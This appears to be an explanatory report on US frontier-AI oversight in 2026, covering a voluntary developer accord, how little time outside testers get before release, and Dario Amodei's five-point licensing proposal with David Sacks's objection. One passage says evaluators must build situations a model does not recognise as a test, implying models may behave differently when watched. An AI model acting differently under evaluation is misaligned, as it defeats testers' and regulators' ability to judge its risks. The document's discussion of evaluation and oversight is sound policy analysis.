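Federal demands on developers have grown since September but have not become law. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Gold reports that the visa applications prompted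 this, the task force's first action.

### How long outside testers get

Under the EU's code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks. Outside testers have usually had much less time. The blogger miclchen collected the published figures up to April 2026 in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, with help from an AI model, and checked some by hand. Many developers disclose no figure, so the list may not be typical. The last row of this selection adds Apollo's later work on GPT-6 Astra.

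| Model | Release | Tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks' access, 3 weeks' work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before launch |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
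| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

Only GPT-5's four weeks reached the European figure. Testers also told Axios that they often share a single connection with a usage limit, so they cannot run large tests in the time they have.

A few days can be enough to find a frequent fault, as SecureBio did in GPT-6.2 Astra. Short access is a bigger problem when a tester needs new experiments. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing suitable experiments would have taken a significant amount of time. Faster computers let testers run an existing test more times, but researchers still need time to read the transcripts and build a situation that the model does not recognise as a test.

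Testers also depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine. Chan told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". Governments can also interfere. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share unreleased models with UK AISI but reversed that request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

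### Amodei's proposal and the objection to it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a much stronger system on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a general pause but argues that developers need to slow down. His outline for American legislation has five elements, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

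- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or deploys one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents;
- compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with government power to block a release, internal deployment or training;
- evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee;
- a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to improve its successors;
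- a limit on how quickly abilities advance across the industry.

This would combine approval with the earlier boundary that METR and Hobbhahn want. Permanent evaluators would also ease the shortage of testing time, since they could start before a model was finished.

Amodei's proposal would still differ from an airworthiness certificate. An aircraft may not carry passengers until the FAA approves it, whereas the proposal would let the government block a model if it presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". If that means a model may go ahead unless someone objects, the difference matters most when the evidence is weak. A test that finds no dangerous answers in a million conversations cannot rule out one in every 10 million. A regulator who must be convinced of safety could refuse the model on those grounds, but one who must show danger would probably have to let it through. A Senate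 draft from September raises the same issue. It would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Amodei's proposed waiting period would work as a stage of deployment within the company. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives its length as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training before a model may do research on improving later ones. If the incidents from Mythos Preview's first six weeks of internal use were spread evenly, a 14-day wait would have covered about a third of them and a 60-day wait all of them. Both figures assume that staff keep using the model heavily for other work during the wait, because incidents appear only when the model is in use.

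David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller rivals. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs and that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The arithmetic supports his point about fixed costs. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.2% of revenue at a company earning $10 billion and 40% at one earning $50 million. Amodei also has a clear commercial interest, although he includes his own company when he says that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

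Exempting small companies would answer Sacks's objection, and New York's law already limits its main duties to developers with over $500 million in revenue. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customise. A company with little revenue could publish such a model, and nobody could recall it. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would cover that company and still exempt most custom business software, but it would require a short screening test for developers of every size.
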